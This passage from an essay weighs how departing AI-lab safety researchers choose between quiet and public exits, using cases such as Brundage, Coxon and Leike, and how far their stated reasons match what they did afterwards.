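People who choose to leave also have to decide how publicly to criticize the company. Critics of a polite exit think it wastes the best chance to press the company. Reporters want to hear from someone who has just resigned from a senior safety job, but a year later the same complaint is no longer news. Public pressure might change the company's behavior or help a regulatory bill pass.

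The usual reply is that a sharply critical departure discourages safety-minded people from applying, so the company hires people who care less and its next dangerous decision meets less resistance. Losing those applicants might matter if staff can still change what the company does, but otherwise little is lost.

Brundage evidently thought lab staff could make a difference. He wrote that culture matters especially at frontier labs because regulation leaves so many decisions to the people who work there, and his mild tone was consistent with that belief. A warm farewell may lead applicants to think all is well, but Brundage reduced that risk by writing in the same essay that no lab was ready for AGI. Carlsmith similarly set out his disagreements when he joined Anthropic so that his arrival would not look like full approval.

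A vague exit gets few of the benefits of either. Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter made only vague references to Anthropic, according to CNN (2026). With no specific charge to answer, the company thanked him for his work and pointed out that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

There is little evidence that public attacks deter applicants. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in 2026 for a senior safety job at OpenAI, nearly two years after Leike's criticism. Zeki's figures are consistent with some deterrence, but pay, growth and the work itself could explain most of the differences between labs. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, against 5.7 at OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta both hired more of the people leaving DeepMind than OpenAI did, and few people would go to Meta mainly for its safety record.

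A polite exit doesn't reliably keep colleagues from leaving either. Brundage thanked Adler and a David Robinson for comments on his draft. Adler left OpenAI the next month. Robinson, presumably the same one, stayed for almost two more years and then called the company's culture broken.

Coxon's exit is the best case for speaking out. He accused senior people in the industry of sounding sensible in the press while expressing fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three researchers from the company, including Coxon, went public that night. Benton had planned to explain his own move eventually, but wrote about it that week.

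Benton and Engels had both left in late August, before Coxon quit, although the cluster of September announcements can look like a wave of resignations that he set off. His post seems to have affected when people spoke more than whether they stayed. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced closer outside assessment within ten weeks of the post, but the Hugging Face hack and the White House accord were also pushing them to do so.

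Staff can also leave politely and criticize later, as Brundage did in his dispute over GPT-2. Later criticism draws somewhat less attention, but the delay gives the critic time to choose a specific claim that outsiders can check, which is harder to do in a resignation letter.

### Stated reasons and later conduct

A stated reason is more convincing if the person gave something up to act on it. Engels says he turned down two offers from leading labs, and Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares. Leike's complaint about OpenAI also fits what he did next, since he continued the same research for an employer he thought would support it better.

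AVERI's rule against taking money from labs is consistent with Brundage's wish to be independent, but running an institute does not fit his complaint that he had too little time for research. He may have decided that auditing mattered more than his own writing, or he may have underestimated how much work the institute would be. Either way, lack of time was probably not his strongest motive.

Carlsmith would see it as a strong reason to leave Anthropic if the job kept him from the public writing he wanted to do. He also hopes he would admit it and leave if joining came to look like a mistake. Both are hard to assess from the inside, because the influences he worried about could also change his judgment. Outsiders will have to go by what he publishes, especially when he disagrees with Anthropic.

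Someone who has not returned to a lab has not necessarily refused to. Ngo, for example, might have seemed to have given up on labs during his year at Cambridge, just before he joined OpenAI. Engels is the only person among these cases known to have had lab offers when he chose a nonprofit, and the evidence for those offers is his own post. It is not known whether any lab has tried to hire Brundage, Adler or Krueger since they left. OpenAI offered to support Brundage's new work, but that is different from offering him a job.

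Critics may get fewer offers, but criticizing one lab does not rule out a job at another. Anthropic hired Leike almost immediately, and Todor Markov worked there when he signed the court brief against OpenAI's restructuring. Krueger, however, would probably refuse a lab job even if she were offered one.

The same uncertainty applies to nonprofit jobs, because declined offers seldom leave a public record. Brundage invited existing organizations to host him and ended up founding his own. He may have done so because none of them offered terms he liked, or because auditing needed a new institution.

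When someone gave their reasons also matters. People write farewell statements before they know how things will turn out, so hindsight is less likely to colour them. But friends or people with a stake in the statement often read it before it is published. Two years ago, Kwon and Altman were among the readers of Brundage's draft, and Kwon later defended OpenAI's approach to publishing after Cunningham left. Carlsmith showed his post to the communications staff of both his old and new employers.

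Later accounts are freer because the author has less to fear from the old employer, but less reliable because the author now has a new career to justify and perhaps donors to persuade. The 2026 podcast summary of Brundage's career, for example, skipped the months when he was undecided. The farewell essay is therefore the better source for motives, though a later statement may be better for complaints about an employer, because people have had time to decide what they can safely say.

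Benton and Engels have so far given only their early reasons. Benton wrote before he started at METR, and Engels within weeks of leaving DeepMind. After a year at METR, they will know how much the labs actually let outsiders see and whether anyone acted on its findings.
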